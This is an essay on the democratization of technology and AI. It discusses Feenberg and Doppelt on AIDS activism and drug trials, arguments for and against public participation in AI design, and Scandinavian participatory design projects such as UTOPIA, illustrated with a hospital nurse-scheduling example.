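According to Doppelt's *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, the doctors saw a clinical trial as research, not treatment, because nobody yet knew whether the drug worked. They thought desperate patients needed protection from false hope and from researchers who might exploit them, so the rules kept untested drugs out of ordinary medical care. Trials admitted only as many patients as the statistics required, gave some of them a placebo, and could exclude people who had already been in another trial. The restrictions were meant to help researchers find out whether the drug worked, which future patients need to know.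 If every patient takes the drug and some improve, researchers cannot easily tell whether the drug was responsible.

Someone dying of an incurable disease weighs the risks differently. Waiting for proof that a drug works protects her from a useless one, but she may die without having tried anything. Activists demanded wider access to both the drugs and the trials.

According to Feenberg, the AIDS epidemic destabilised the medical system by bringing it thousands of patients it could not cure. Patients usually face their doctors alone, but many of these patients could act together because they belonged to networks that the gay rights movement had built before doctors first diagnosed the disease.

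Feenberg defends their demand by appealing to medicine's own ethic that doctors should care for people as well as cure them. He cites evidence that taking part in a trial can be good for patients even when the drug does not cure them. He concludes that trials are one of the few forms of care medicine can offer the incurably ill, and that doctors should design them to serve patients as well as science. Doppelt points out that this conclusion is modest, since Feenberg does not claim that dying patients have a right to experimental drugs. Feenberg still thinks the main purpose of a trial is to gain knowledge, and he accepts that wider access can conflict with it.

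The activists won wider access and changed some of the rules, which is good evidence that patients can influence a highly technical field. Feenberg and Doppelt do not settle whether the looser rules helped patients live longer or slowed the search for better drugs.

### Doppelt's objection

Gerald Doppelt, a political philosopher, accepts that technologies embody choices that could have gone differently, but objects that this gives nobody a reason to prefer one group's choice to another's. Suppose office workers win more pleasant equipment, and people who weren't consulted lose their jobs as a result. Users have taken power over a technology, but it would be odd to call the result democratic, especially if the winners and losers were already divided by race or class. The same could happen in a hospital if senior nurses had the knowledge, power and opportunity to change the scheduling software,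 and organised to have it give the night shifts to junior nurses.

Doppelt thinks Feenberg uses different ideas of democracy in his theory and his examples. The theory is about who takes part in decisions (political agency), but the examples are convincing because they concern whether people end up with the same rights, opportunities and standing as others (equality).

Doppelt's main case is the campaign for pavement ramps. Disabled people were supposed to be equal citizens, but kerbs and steps kept them out of public life. Doppelt argues that ramps would have been a democratic change even if somebody else had demanded them. It also mattered that disabled people won the ramps themselves, because this made others recognise them as citizens claiming their rights. Similarly, he thinks the AIDS campaign was democratic because it raised the standing of a despised minority. He sees no democratization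 in the Minitel case, because users just got a product they liked better, and companies change products to please customers all the time.

He also finds that Feenberg uses a standard the theory does not contain. German and Scandinavian unions won a share in managing technology, yet Feenberg was disappointed because the technical codes hardly changed. If a share of power were enough, Feenberg would have had no reason to be disappointed.

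Doppelt's other objection concerns private property. Feenberg has an answer to a factory owner who refuses to change a machine because it is the most efficient one available. But the owner may also say, "It's my factory," and can do so while admitting that other designs would work equally well. This appeals to a moral tradition going back to the English philosopher John Locke, in which owners may do as they like with what they have acquired fairly. To answer the owner, the workers need a right strong enough to limit his, and Doppelt says that Feenberg does not provide one.

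### Feenberg's reply

Feenberg admits in his published reply, *Democratizing Technology*, that he has not worked out an explicit ethical theory. On property, he says that businesses rarely rest their case on ownership alone. They usually add that leaving owners free serves the public by keeping production efficient, and governments often regulate anyway when health and safety are at stake. This describes such disputes fairly, but it does not answer Doppelt's question about which side ought to win, because governments may often overrule owners without being right to do so.

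Feenberg judges demands by a standard from what he calls the humanistic tradition, which holds that a good society lets people develop their capacities as fully as possible. Critics will ask who decides which capacities are worth developing. He answers that nobody can prove the answer from first principles, but people can learn from history. Democratic revolutions showed that the lower classes could take political responsibility, and universal education showed that nearly everyone could learn to read. Demands that continue this development count as progress, while racism and Nazism do not. White workers who used their power in a factory to oppress workers of another race might be following a democratic procedure, but Feenberg says they would fail other tests of democracy.

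Feenberg also rejects the choice between agency and equality. Patients wanted influence over trials in order to get better care and more respect. Otherwise, few would have bothered with committees and procedures. He accepts that the same benefits would have been democratic in substance if doctors had granted them unasked, but he thinks reform from above is uncommon. He and Doppelt still disagree about AIDS. Feenberg thinks the change was democratic because terminally ill people gained a voice, and that the gay rights movement happened to give them the means. He also regards conversation on a network such as Minitel as a modern form of free speech and free assembly. That describes the student strike well, but it is less convincing for customers who paid by the minute to flirt with bots.

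Feenberg's standard excludes the worst demands but gives little help in choosing between ordinary ones. Suppose that nurses with small children and nurses without children both want their weekends free. Both groups would use the time to live fuller lives, so Feenberg's standard does not favor either. Doppelt's standard helps when one group starts out worse off, as the junior nurses in Taiwan did under the old rosters. If the groups start out equal, Doppelt's standard does not favor either group, and a fair procedure may be the best anyone can do.

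Feenberg and Doppelt therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both think that whether a change is democratic depends on who took part and on what the change does to other people. Feenberg quotes an earlier book of his, which says that all public participation should count as democratic if it respects civil rights. Doppelt would want stronger limits, because the people who lost their jobs when the office workers got better equipment may not have had their civil rights violated.

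### Hydroxychloroquine

It is easy to sympathise with the AIDS patients who rejected medical caution. In 2020 many people demanded hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a Covid-19 treatment before trials had shown whether it worked. Large randomised trials later found that it did not help patients in hospital. Tina Sikka uses this episode to test the theory, according to Cressman's *The Necessity of Critique*, the introduction to a 2022 collection on Feenberg.

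Sikka argues that more communication among AIDS patients helped to open up a paternalistic system, but that during the pandemic, in a polarised media environment, more communication distorted the attempt to democratise medicine. She concludes that such an environment can stop democratic values from having their usual effect, not that Feenberg's theory is wrong. She proposes an ethic of care, which gives people's responsibility for each other at least as much weight as their freedom to speak.

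The two campaigns would have been hard to tell apart at the time. In both, frightened people wanted an unproven drug and distrusted official caution, and doctors could reply that their hopes were false. Doppelt's standard separates the campaigns to some extent, because the people who wanted hydroxychloroquine were not, as a group, fighting for equal standing. The standard is still limited, since a stigmatised minority can also demand a drug that does not work.

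Feenberg's requirement of knowledge seems more relevant. He says power without knowledge is as likely to be self-destructive as fulfilling. But early in an epidemic people disagree about who is well informed, and the experts are sometimes wrong. Feenberg recalls that medical professionals once exaggerated the risks of letting a woman's partner or friend into the delivery room, a practice that is now routine.

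A more useful test may be whether a demand leaves people able to find out that they were mistaken. AIDS activists wanted places in drug trials as well as the drugs themselves, and a trial can show that a drug doesn't work. People who demand that doctors prescribe a drug whatever the trials find give up this way of discovering a mistake. Their demand can also harm people outside the campaign. Lupus patients also take hydroxychloroquine, for example, and may run short if many other people want it.

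Feenberg admits that the public makes mistakes, but he argues that people become competent to decide by being given responsibility, as voters did when democracies extended the vote. He thinks the public "has not done so badly" in technical matters so far. This is a better argument for putting patients on the committees that design trials than for approving drugs by popular demand, because patients on a committee have to deal with the evidence and can learn from it, while people who sign a petition may never hear what happened next.

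Hans Radder, who also contributed to the 2022 collection, appeals to the common good. By Cressman's account, he uses democracy as a standard for judging whether a technology is feasible and desirable, and he applies it to the Dutch government's attempts to develop a Covid-19 tracking app. Appealing to the common good fills a gap, because participant interests are the interests of particular groups. Someone who installs a tracking app may gain little from it herself while protecting many strangers, and a theory that considered only her own interests would miss this. But people who fear infection and people who fear surveillance can both claim to defend the common good. Radder's standard requires each side to consider everyone, and they may still disagree after doing so.

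### Does Feenberg expect too much agreement?

Romele (2022), in *Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?*, argues that Feenberg relies on a rational consensus that people will not reach. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that people can settle public questions by reasoning together as equals. Feenberg criticises Habermas, but Romele thinks Feenberg returns to the same ideal when he recommends "collegiality", in which the members of an organisation share power. Drawing on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, Romele replies that people judge an argument partly by the status of whoever makes it, and that those who argue best have often written the rules of debate. For example, a junior nurse who disputes the overtime budget with the hospital's finance director is at a disadvantage even if her argument is right and the director is polite.

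Romele also thinks Feenberg is too optimistic about creative appropriation. Some of it is harmful, as when people in the United States misuse fentanyl patches. Companies can absorb much of the rest, as Romele thinks happened with Minitel, when the telephone company adapted to what users were doing and made a steady profit. After much criticism, Facebook offered fifty gender options in 2014, which placated its critics and also gave it more data about its users.

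His alternative comes from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks that conflict is a permanent and valuable part of democracy. In her "agonistic" view, opponents do not have to agree, but they must treat each other as legitimate contenders rather than enemies to destroy. Romele would apply this to technology by giving all the contenders equal resources and letting them reopen decisions in repeated cycles. He acknowledges that a large company can outlast a small group, and that somebody eventually has to finish a product that will suit some people and exclude others. A hospital, for example, must publish next month's roster whether or not the nurses agree about it, but it could reconsider the weights every six months and pay for the nurses to have their own analyst.

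The criticism is only partly fair. Feenberg says in his lecture that people may eventually agree on the facts and on a technical solution, but he stresses "eventually" and expects long disputes first. Romele's point is stronger for conflicts that are not about facts. Nurses can agree on every figure about night work and still not want to do it. But Romele's approach does not show which demands are democratic, since it also treats the people who campaigned for hydroxychloroquine as legitimate contenders. It is more useful for protecting people who lose a dispute, because they keep their standing and can try again.

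Feenberg also hopes that many local struggles will join into a larger movement, giving AIDS patients, environmentalists and Minitel hackers lasting influence over design. Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, doubts that this will happen. He says egalitarian groups tend to distrust authority and insist on unanimity, so they often split and have trouble keeping large alliances together. Their interests may also conflict. For example, patients who want faster access to drugs could easily disagree about testing with environmentalists who want more caution about chemicals.

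Thomson mainly objects that Feenberg makes Heidegger more fatalistic than he was. Heidegger thought people could escape the modern way of treating everything as a resource, and he recommended using devices while staying free to let them go. Thomson's example is the Amish, who sometimes live with a new device for years before their community decides whether it will bring members together or pull them apart. They have accepted electric barbecues and rejected cars, and some leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight. They have a collective control that Minitel users never had, because they can refuse a technology without waiting for its owner to change it. But Thomson concedes that Heidegger thought too poorly of democracy to leave room for a democratic technology, so his correction barely changes Feenberg's political conclusion.

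### Problems that nobody has noticed

Feenberg's approach can be useful for software. In the 2011 lecture he discussed plans to automate teaching, which in the late 1990s led university administrators to hope that programs and videos could replace professors. Online education had begun in the early 1980s as discussion between people, because the technology could do nothing else. He saw two competing technical codes, one built on conversation and the other on mechanisation, and compared the situation to the early days of the bicycle. Marit de Jong and Robert Prey, whose chapter Cressman also summarises, extend the approach to the recommender systems of Spotify, Amazon and Netflix. They trace these systems to behaviourist psychology, which studied what people do and ignored why.

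In these cases a critic has already found something to object to. Van Den Eede (2022), in *The Algorithmic Thing, The Real, and Contestation*, argues that Feenberg's theory applies only once people have recognised a problem, and that AI makes this harder because users, and increasingly experts, can barely see how such systems work. Van Den Eede draws on Heidegger's idea of "breakdown", the moment when a tool such as a boiler fails and its user suddenly notices it. An algorithm can treat people badly while appearing to work perfectly, so they may not notice the problem.

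Suppose a scheduling system grants 85% of the requests from one group of 50 nurses and 80% of the requests from another group of 50. If each nurse makes four requests a month, a nurse in the second group has, on average, one more request denied every five months than a nurse in the first. She will probably think she was unlucky. Over a year, though, her group has 120 more requests denied than it would at the first group's rate (50 × 48 × 0.05). These nurses have an interest in changing the system and some power to do so, but they don't know about the disparity that would prompt them to use that power.

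Feenberg partly answers this in his reply to Doppelt, where he says that experts can sometimes identify participant interests on behalf of people who are unaware of them, as health professionals do when a harm takes years to appear. In the Taiwanese hospital, it took researchers with access to the records to measure how unfair the handmade rosters had been to junior nurses. Software keeps a complete log, which might make such patterns easier to find if the hospital lets somebody examine it.

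Any arrangement that relies on people to complain, including courts and markets, has trouble with harm that people don't notice. This is a bigger problem for Feenberg because he holds that democratizing technology is mainly about initiative and participation, and only secondarily about legal rights. The nurses in the second group cannot take the initiative until they see the totals, so they would first need a right to see them, which the law or a union contract could provide.

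## Do people affected by AI have a right to a say in its design?

A nurse who can see how the scheduling system treats her group still has no say in how it works. People who think she should have one argue that participation gives better results, makes power legitimate, protects people from arbitrary power, or treats them as equals. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others, and the arguments do not all support the same amount of participation.

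### Better results

On this argument, a hospital should design its scheduling system in whatever way works best. Nurses and patients know things about their work and lives that designers do not. Their participation will therefore improve the system, so the hospital should invite it.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, point out that this argument makes participation depend on evidence about its results. If the hospital could get an equally good system from a survey and a clever programmer, it would owe the nurses nothing more. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, add that the fair comparison is with competent experts, not biased ones, and that people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests.

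A mathematical version of the argument uses the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each voter independently has a 60% chance of choosing it. A majority vote among three people will be right about 65% of the time, among 11 about 75%, and among 101 about 98%. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, a majority vote among 101 will be right about 2% of the time.

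Steingrüber and Baum say that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, although weaker versions of it exist. For example, nurses who discuss the roster over lunch do not judge it independently. Experts could also hold a vote and claim the same benefit. And the theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether a roster will leave a morning shift short of staff. There may be no right answer to whether a free weekend matters more than a night's sleep. Lin reports a more modest claim, that a group whose members think differently will notice more of the risks. For that, the hospital needs a few nurses who know about different problems, not 101 votes.

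### Legitimate power

Anyone who restricts other people's freedom should be able to justify it. AI designers cannot justify a restriction by proving that their values are correct, because reasonable people disagree about values and nobody knows how to settle the disagreement. But a restriction may be justified if the people subject to it had a fair say in making it, so they should have that say.

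Steingrüber and Baum, who set out this reasoning, think its defenders must prove that AI systems can coerce people, that this coercion is wrong unless justified, that a democratic procedure provides the justification, and that experts cannot solve the problem another way.

One problem with the democratic procedure is that its own rules contain values. An equal vote assumes that everyone's opinion should count equally, and a senior nurse might reasonably reject this. If the rules also need a justification, it is unclear where it could come from. People may also agree on very little. Even if all the nurses endorsed a "fair" roster, somebody would still have to choose the weights.

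Experts might use a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as scoring each option on every moral view and weighting the scores by how likely each view is to be correct. Suppose a designer is 60% confident that equal sharing matters most and 40% confident that nurses' requests do. Roster A scores 8 on the first view and 2 on the second, while roster B scores 6 on both. A gets 5.6 (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2) and B gets 6, so the designer should choose B. But if the designer were 70% confident in equal sharing, A would get 6.2 and be the better choice. A nurse could fairly object that her roster shouldn't depend on how confident the designer feels.

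Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and democratic procedures may each be insufficient alone. They suggest combining the two, for example by asking the public which considerations matter and letting experts add any that are missing. This seems sensible. The worry about justifying the rules applies to parliaments too, but few people think it makes elections pointless.

### Arbitrary power

*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) starts from the idea that it is wrong to leave people at the mercy of someone else's will, even if that person treats them well. Developers and the organisations that use their systems have this power when an algorithm determines who gets a benefit or what people see online. Affected people therefore need some control that does not depend on the developers' goodwill.

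They compare this to rule by a benevolent dictator, whose subjects live well but have no guarantee that this will last. Political philosophers call such a relationship "domination". The argument applies to the managers in Taiwan even though they used their weights in a way that helped junior nurses, because they could change the weights next month and the nurses could not stop them.

This is also an argument against participation that a developer can cancel at will. However, it supports a check on power more clearly than a seat on the design team. A union contract that fixed the weights, enforced by an arbitrator, would protect even a nurse who had never met a designer.

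### Equal standing

Wielinga and Buijsman defend what they call a relational justification, based on the principle that people ought to treat each other as equals. They argue that a designer who shapes someone's life without listening to her treats her as if her view does not count. Those affected should therefore have a voice, and designers should take it seriously, even if the system turns out no better.

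They rely on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who thought justice concerns more than who gets what. For Young, people suffer domination when others set the conditions of their actions and they have no such power in return. They suffer oppression when institutions keep them from developing their abilities or expressing their experience. A welfare algorithm ordered by an elected government might not dominate the people it assesses, but it could still oppress a group whose experience nobody considered.

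Wielinga and Buijsman also cite psychological research finding that people tend to be more satisfied with a decision when they have had a chance to speak and the decision-maker has shown a willingness to consider their needs. In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Members thought it was fairer after they could try out changes and discuss them, even though 80% of the groups left the division as it was. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. Members may have valued having a voice, or they may have discovered that the algorithm had already found the best division.

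These studies measure whether a procedure seems fair, and a skilled manager could make nurses feel heard while ignoring them. The argument therefore depends more on its moral premise than on the experiments. That premise is attractive, but it does not establish how much participation equality requires. A hospital might treat its nurses as equals by letting them elect two representatives, without consulting all 156 about every weight.

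### Technologies as social structures

Richard Sclove, an American writer on technology and democracy, argued in 1995 that people should have a say in technology because they should have a say in the basic structures of their society, and technologies are among those structures. In a passage that Maas and Moreno Inglés quote, he says that technologies physically force people to comply, open some opportunities and close others, shape how people relate to each other, and affect people who never use them.

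Sclove's argument explains why the patient has a claim. She never opens the scheduling app, but it helps determine whether her nurse has slept. However, nearly every technology affects somebody's life a little, including door handles and office printers, and people don't want a public meeting about each one. The argument therefore needs a threshold for how much a technology must affect people before they have a right to a say in its design.

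### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI.

Himmelreich first objects that the demand for participation rests on weak grounds. Participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, he holds that power can need democratic legitimation when it coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or involves them in a system of cooperation. He thinks AI does not meet these conditions, because it is coercive only where an institution such as a court already was, its pervasive effects come from surrounding social structures, and it does not create or extend systems of cooperation.

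He also considers new forms of participation redundant because they overlap with existing legislatures and agencies. He argues that they use up resources in a way that causes injustice, since marginalised people have the least time, money and freedom to organise. And he calls the proposal morally myopic, meaning that it would create oversights and moral problems of its own. For example, nurses who design a roster together might focus on their own weekends and forget the agency staff who cover for them.

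Himmelreich's last objection is that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to demand it. Lin explains that Himmelreich is mainly thinking of democracy as competitive elections or the fair counting of preferences. These procedures are neutral between moral views, so a majority can use them to confirm a discriminatory system.

Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive side of government more democratic. He would presumably rather have a health regulator that answers to the public than a citizens' panel for every hospital algorithm.

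### Is it coercion if nobody can opt out?

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people, in a broad sense, because medicine, finance and the courts now depend on it so heavily that people in modern societies cannot avoid it. They concede that a single application may create no new coercion, but say that the use of AI across society as a whole does.

This reply stretches the word "coercion" too far. People cannot opt out of their country's currency either, but that does not mean that someone is coercing them whenever they buy something. A claim about society as a whole also does not give an individual nurse grounds to complain about her scheduling software.

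A better test, from Steingrüber and Baum, is whether people can go elsewhere without great difficulty. Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove. Its user can buy the meat herself or switch to another assistant, so nobody has coerced her. If shops accepted orders only through that assistant, she would have a much stronger case. By this test, a nurse with several hospitals nearby has a weaker case than one whose only possible employer has adopted the system.

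The patient's case shows that coercion is not the only thing that matters. Nobody is using the roster to make her do anything. Her complaint is that a tired nurse might give her the wrong dose. The usual answer to such complaints is that people who dislike a service can leave, but she may have arrived by ambulance, with no choice of hospital. Being unable to opt out strengthens her claim to some protection, though it doesn't make the roster coercive.

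Himmelreich's argument is weaker when he attributes all the pervasive effects of AI to the institutions around it. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that social media networks and search engines could not have their present influence without their algorithms. This is harder to show for the hospital, because wards had rosters long before they had software. But when Shia and colleagues changed only the weights, the share of requests granted in the same hospital fell by about ten percentage points, so the design itself had an effect.

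He is right that the hospital had power over its nurses before it bought the software, but this supports the nurse's claim more than it weakens it. If a hospital's power over working hours already needs justification, it still needs justification when some of it is moved into a program. This does mean that her claim is mainly about the roster, and would be just as strong if a manager wrote the roster by hand.

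### Replies to the other objections

Wielinga and Buijsman answer the charge of redundancy by arguing that laws leave many important choices open. For example, a law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text would not show that the public had agreed to let companies replace their translators. This is true, but a legislature may leave a matter open because it wants employers and workers to settle it themselves. Their stronger example is research on Dutch municipalities, which found that civil servants often developed algorithms on their own authority, so in those cases elected politicians had not made the choice either.

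The strength of the cost objection depends on how much participation someone proposes. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that cities should scale participation to the risk and compare its cost with the cost of harmful systems, including repairs and lost trust. In the Taiwanese hospital, a panel of one nurse from each of the eight departments, meeting for two hours a month, would take 16 hours of nurses' time each month, compared with the 208 hours a month that the software saved those departments.

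Paying participants would make it easier for poorer people to attend, but would not remove every injustice. Wielinga and Buijsman discuss the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus's warning that organisations can exploit marginalised people by including them. A committee may use a disabled member's knowledge mainly to make a product sell better, or demand proof of discrimination that no victim could provide. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest involving people more in governing systems than in designing them, because governing gives them more control and relies less on their unpaid expertise. They accept that some people, such as those too ill to work, may need others to represent them.

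They also reply that a procedure that gives oppressed groups effective representation would probably reduce injustice, though they admit that other remedies might reduce it more. This answers Himmelreich only because it requires more than counting votes fairly. He might well agree with that requirement, since his complaint is partly that democracy does too little if it means merely counting votes fairly.

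*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) calls eight common sceptical arguments misconceptions, but allows that democratization may have drawbacks. In *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann grants that democracies can be slow, misinformed and dismissive of experts, but thinks control by company boards is worse. This is a fair reply to someone who would leave AI to the companies, but Himmelreich would not, so it doesn't answer his worry about moral myopia.

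### Could people get enough control some other way?

Consumers can often control a product by refusing to buy it. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, imagines a product that a quarter of people like, half hate and the rest do not care about. He thinks it would plainly be wrong to ban it just because more people hate it than like it. For a chatbot or a writing assistant, the market may give people more control than voting would, because someone who switches products gets the one she chose, while her vote among millions would almost certainly not change the result.

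However, the hospital, not the nurse, bought the scheduling system, so the vendor has to please the hospital. The nurse could look for another job, but that is a drastic step to take over one weight in a formula, and the next employer may not tell her how its software works. The patient is even less likely to choose a hospital based on how it schedules its nurses.

Elected legislatures serve the patient better. She can vote whether or not she ever uses the software, and a law on minimum staffing protects her while she is unconscious. *Power to the People?* (2022), which broadly favours participation in AI, says that democratic institutions and laws are better suited to settling some values. But Lin warns that legislators may lack expertise or move too slowly. Legislators are also unlikely to decide how heavily a fatigue score should count weekend work. Legislation can also require participation.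 A San Francisco ordinance banned facial recognition in policing and required meaningful public input before the city acquired surveillance technology.

Professional expertise also protects the patient. She would rather have a pharmacist check her dose than have people vote on it, and clinicians have a duty to look after patients who cannot speak for themselves. A sleep researcher can tell the hospital how consecutive night shifts affect the error rate, but has no special expertise in whether one nurse's childcare should come before another's rest. *The urban right to AI* proposes that residents decide the goals and acceptable risks of AI in public spaces, while experts work out the technical details within those limits. This division is useful, but the roles overlap because residents need experts to tell them what the risks are, and technical choices can change who bears those risks.

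Some critics would object to rule by experts even if the experts were always right. In *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, which Stone summarises, Sean Donahue argues that such rule would deny a people the chance to achieve something morally good together. This argument is more persuasive for a nation's laws than for a ward's roster, although nurses may take some pride in having worked out a fair one.

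The remaining alternative is to let people adjust their own tools. A nurse who uses an AI program to tidy up her notes should be able to choose its language and tone without interference from a committee of colleagues. A roster is different, because if she has Sunday off, someone else has to work that shift. If every nurse set her preferences to "no weekends", the hospital would still need a rule for deciding whose preferences to override. Individual settings also give patients no say, because patients have no settings to adjust.

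### Who should count as affected?

Under the all-affected principle, which Lin takes from the political theorist Robert Goodin, anyone a decision will affect should have some power to influence it. Lin observes that, for AI, this could include almost everyone. If everyone affected had an equal vote, a hospital's thousands of patients could outvote its 156 nurses on who works at Christmas.

It seems more reasonable to give people influence according to how much they stand to lose. Nurses would then have most of the say over weekend shifts, and patients would have more over how many nurses work at night. Someone still has to judge how much each group stands to lose, and Maas and Moreno Inglés note that designers usually decide whom to invite. This lets designers leave out people who might object.

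Maas and Moreno Inglés would involve representative groups, since involving everyone is impractical. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that elections tend to produce representatives whom people accept, while a lottery is more likely to produce representatives who resemble the people they represent. Neither method would include patients who are in intensive care. A hospital could invite former patients, relatives or a patients' advocate instead, though the former patients would all be people who recovered enough to leave.

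Including people also means including those whose opinions the organisers dislike. Masley quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, discusses a nine-member ethics board that Google set up to give outsiders some oversight. Critics campaigned against one member, the conservative president of the Heritage Foundation, because of remarks she had made about gay and transgender people. Other members resigned, and the board collapsed within about a week. Suleyman concluded that people have to sit down with those they fundamentally disagree with.

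### What may a majority not impose?

Hearing everyone does not protect a minority if the majority can then do what it likes. Masley gives the example of a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If residents vote on every building, they may well reject the mosque. He contrasts this with a pluralist democracy, in which people jointly control their government but cannot force one idea of the good life on each other. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* similarly says that democracy requires more than majority rule. Citizens need rights such as free political speech, as well as limits on the inequalities that keep some of them out of politics.

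Nurses on a ward could reasonably vote on whether shifts should last eight or twelve hours, but not vote to abolish a colleague's legal rest breaks, give one ethnic group the worst shifts, or take away the junior nurses' votes. Doppelt's worry about users who gain power at others' expense applies to these last three decisions. A vote would not make them fair, because voting relies on the equal standing that they would take away.

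Some impositions are harder to notice. Young called a dominant group's habit of treating its own experience as the norm "cultural imperialism", and this was part of why she wanted guaranteed representation for oppressed groups. Suppose 40 nurses on a ward of 50 want Sundays off and the other ten keep Saturday as their holy day. A rule that shares out free Sundays equally would look neutral and would probably win a vote, but it would give the ten an equal share of something they don't need. The ward could instead give every nurse an equal number of days off on their chosen day of rest. But the ten could not use their minority status to refuse all weekend work, because their colleagues would then have to do it.

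## How do designers and users design a tool together?

When a hospital gives its nurses a say in the design of a scheduling system, most of the nurses and programmers have never done each other's jobs. Norwegian metalworkers had a similar problem in 1970, when companies were starting to use computers to plan and control factory work. Their union, the Iron and Metal Workers' Union, set up its own research project, with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard as leading researcher.

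### The Norwegian metalworkers

The project began as ordinary research. As Pelle Ehn recounts in *Scandinavian Design*, two researchers and two union officials planned to study a few computer systems, survey the union's goals and draw up demands. Local union branches at four workplaces would comment on the work. But the union found it could not use the results. Managers had discussed planning systems for decades and knew what they wanted, while the union had no settled goals.

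The researchers and the local branches then swapped roles. The branches chose problems from their own workplaces, and the researchers helped investigate them. Groups of workers met at least twice a week for two or three hours and did homework in between. One group evaluated a production information system the company was still developing, and another proposed a new way to organise an assembly line.

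The best-known result was a series of "data agreements", an early form of the agreements that some unions now negotiate about AI. The union signed the first with a single company in 1974, and a national agreement followed in April 1975. Managers had to tell shop stewards about new computer systems in language non-specialists could understand, early enough for them to respond, and had to let them see the documentation. Workers also began electing "data shop stewards" to handle these matters. The agreements mainly guaranteed information and a chance to comment, which is closer to consultation than to sharing the decision.

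A Swedish project called DEMOS showed that a seat on a committee can achieve little. The State Railways wanted a planning system for its locomotive repair shop in Örebro that would split each job into tiny timed steps, such as crawling into position and removing a pin. Union representatives sat on management's project groups, but the groups discussed only technical matters, not who should plan the work. In 1976 the union set up its own 14-member investigation, which concluded that the system had to stop until there was an agreement about it. Management accepted this, and the repair workers designed an alternative in which teams planned their own work. Ehn concludes that a union needs to build its own knowledge separately before it can design anything with management.

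### UTOPIA

The early projects also showed that unions could achieve little by negotiating over machines that others had already designed. So in 1981 the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and a group of Swedish and Danish researchers led by Ehn set out to design new ones. Newspapers were replacing manual page layout with computers, which threatened typographers' jobs. Lundin (2011), in *Designing Democracy*, contrasts the resistance of British and American print unions with the Nordic unions' hope that workers could keep their occupations if they helped to develop the technology. The graphic workers asked for tools that would use and extend their skills, training to go with them, and good-quality newspapers. The project's name, UTOPIA, was a Scandinavian acronym for roughly this list.

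About fifteen people took part, five of them graphic workers. They drew up requirements for TIPS, a system for page layout and image processing that the Swedish state-owned publisher Liber was developing. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* tested the image-processing part in production. In 1983 the project published a list of what workers should require from any new system, and unions used the list in local negotiations.

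The labour movement's backing gave the project money, time and partners. Most of the funding came from a government technology board and the Swedish Center for Working Life, a research institute that Parliament had created to bring researchers and unions together. One partner, *Aftonbladet*, was a Social Democratic paper. Lundin thinks the project would probably not have happened without this network, and Ehn admits that ordinary companies did not offer such conditions.

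TIPS did not do well commercially. Several newspapers tested it, but Liber ran short of capital before it had a finished product and sold the rights to a company mainly interested in image processing. The workers who had helped design TIPS did not own it. Ehn blames the limited resources of small countries, not the method. A sceptic could reply that a method dependent on public money and a friendly newspaper is unproven in a market.

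Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, who ran UTOPIA, say in their 2000 retrospective, *Co-operative Design*, that the project's main results were its methods and what the union learned about the new technology. Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations much more often than their British and American counterparts. Strong unions and favourable laws may explain this at least as well as UTOPIA does.

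### What a questionnaire misses

The UTOPIA designers began with interviews and diagrams of how information moved through a newspaper, but these did not work well. Ehn explains why with an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who knows the height of Mont Blanc can state it, but someone who knows how a clarinet sounds may be unable to describe it. Similarly, a questionnaire can collect the steps typographers follow to lay out a page, but not their sense of balance, because they recognise a well-balanced page by looking at it.

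In workplace observation, designers watch people work, ask about what they have just seen, and sometimes try the job themselves. They can then notice habits that people follow without thinking of them as rules. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025) notes that the head nurses who draw up the hospital's rosters by hand rely on implicit as well as explicit knowledge. For example, an observer might notice that a head nurse never puts two inexperienced nurses on the same night, even if she wrote on a form only that she follows the rest rules.

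In a future workshop, a group lists what is wrong with the present situation, then imagines a better one without worrying about cost or rules, and finally works out which parts are achievable and who would have to act. A questionnaire mostly offers options its author has already thought of, but nurses in a workshop might decide that they want a pool of substitutes shared between wards more than they want better scheduling software.

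A mock-up is an inexpensive model of a tool that does not exist yet. The UTOPIA project made its mock-ups from wood, paper and cardboard, and typographers laid out pages on them as if they were real. One was an empty box labelled "desktop laser printer". In 1982 such printers existed only in research laboratories, but the box reminded the typographers of their old proofing machine, and they could work out how they would use it. At a mock-up, a typographer could say that the screen had to show a full spread and also demonstrate how he cropped a picture.

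In cooperative prototyping, users try real tasks on a partly working program while a designer sits beside them and changes it. This uncovers problems that appear only after several steps. For example, a nurse may find that swapping a shift has broken a colleague's rest period.

All these methods depend on mutual learning, in which designers learn about the work and users learn what the technology could do. Typographers would not have asked for a laser printer in any questionnaire, because they had never heard of one.

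The methods have drawbacks too. Ehn concedes that starting from existing skills may hinder really new designs. He also concedes that most users found design work boring, sometimes so boring that they stopped coming. Questionnaires remain useful because they can reach every nurse in a hospital, including those who would not criticise the roster in front of their manager.

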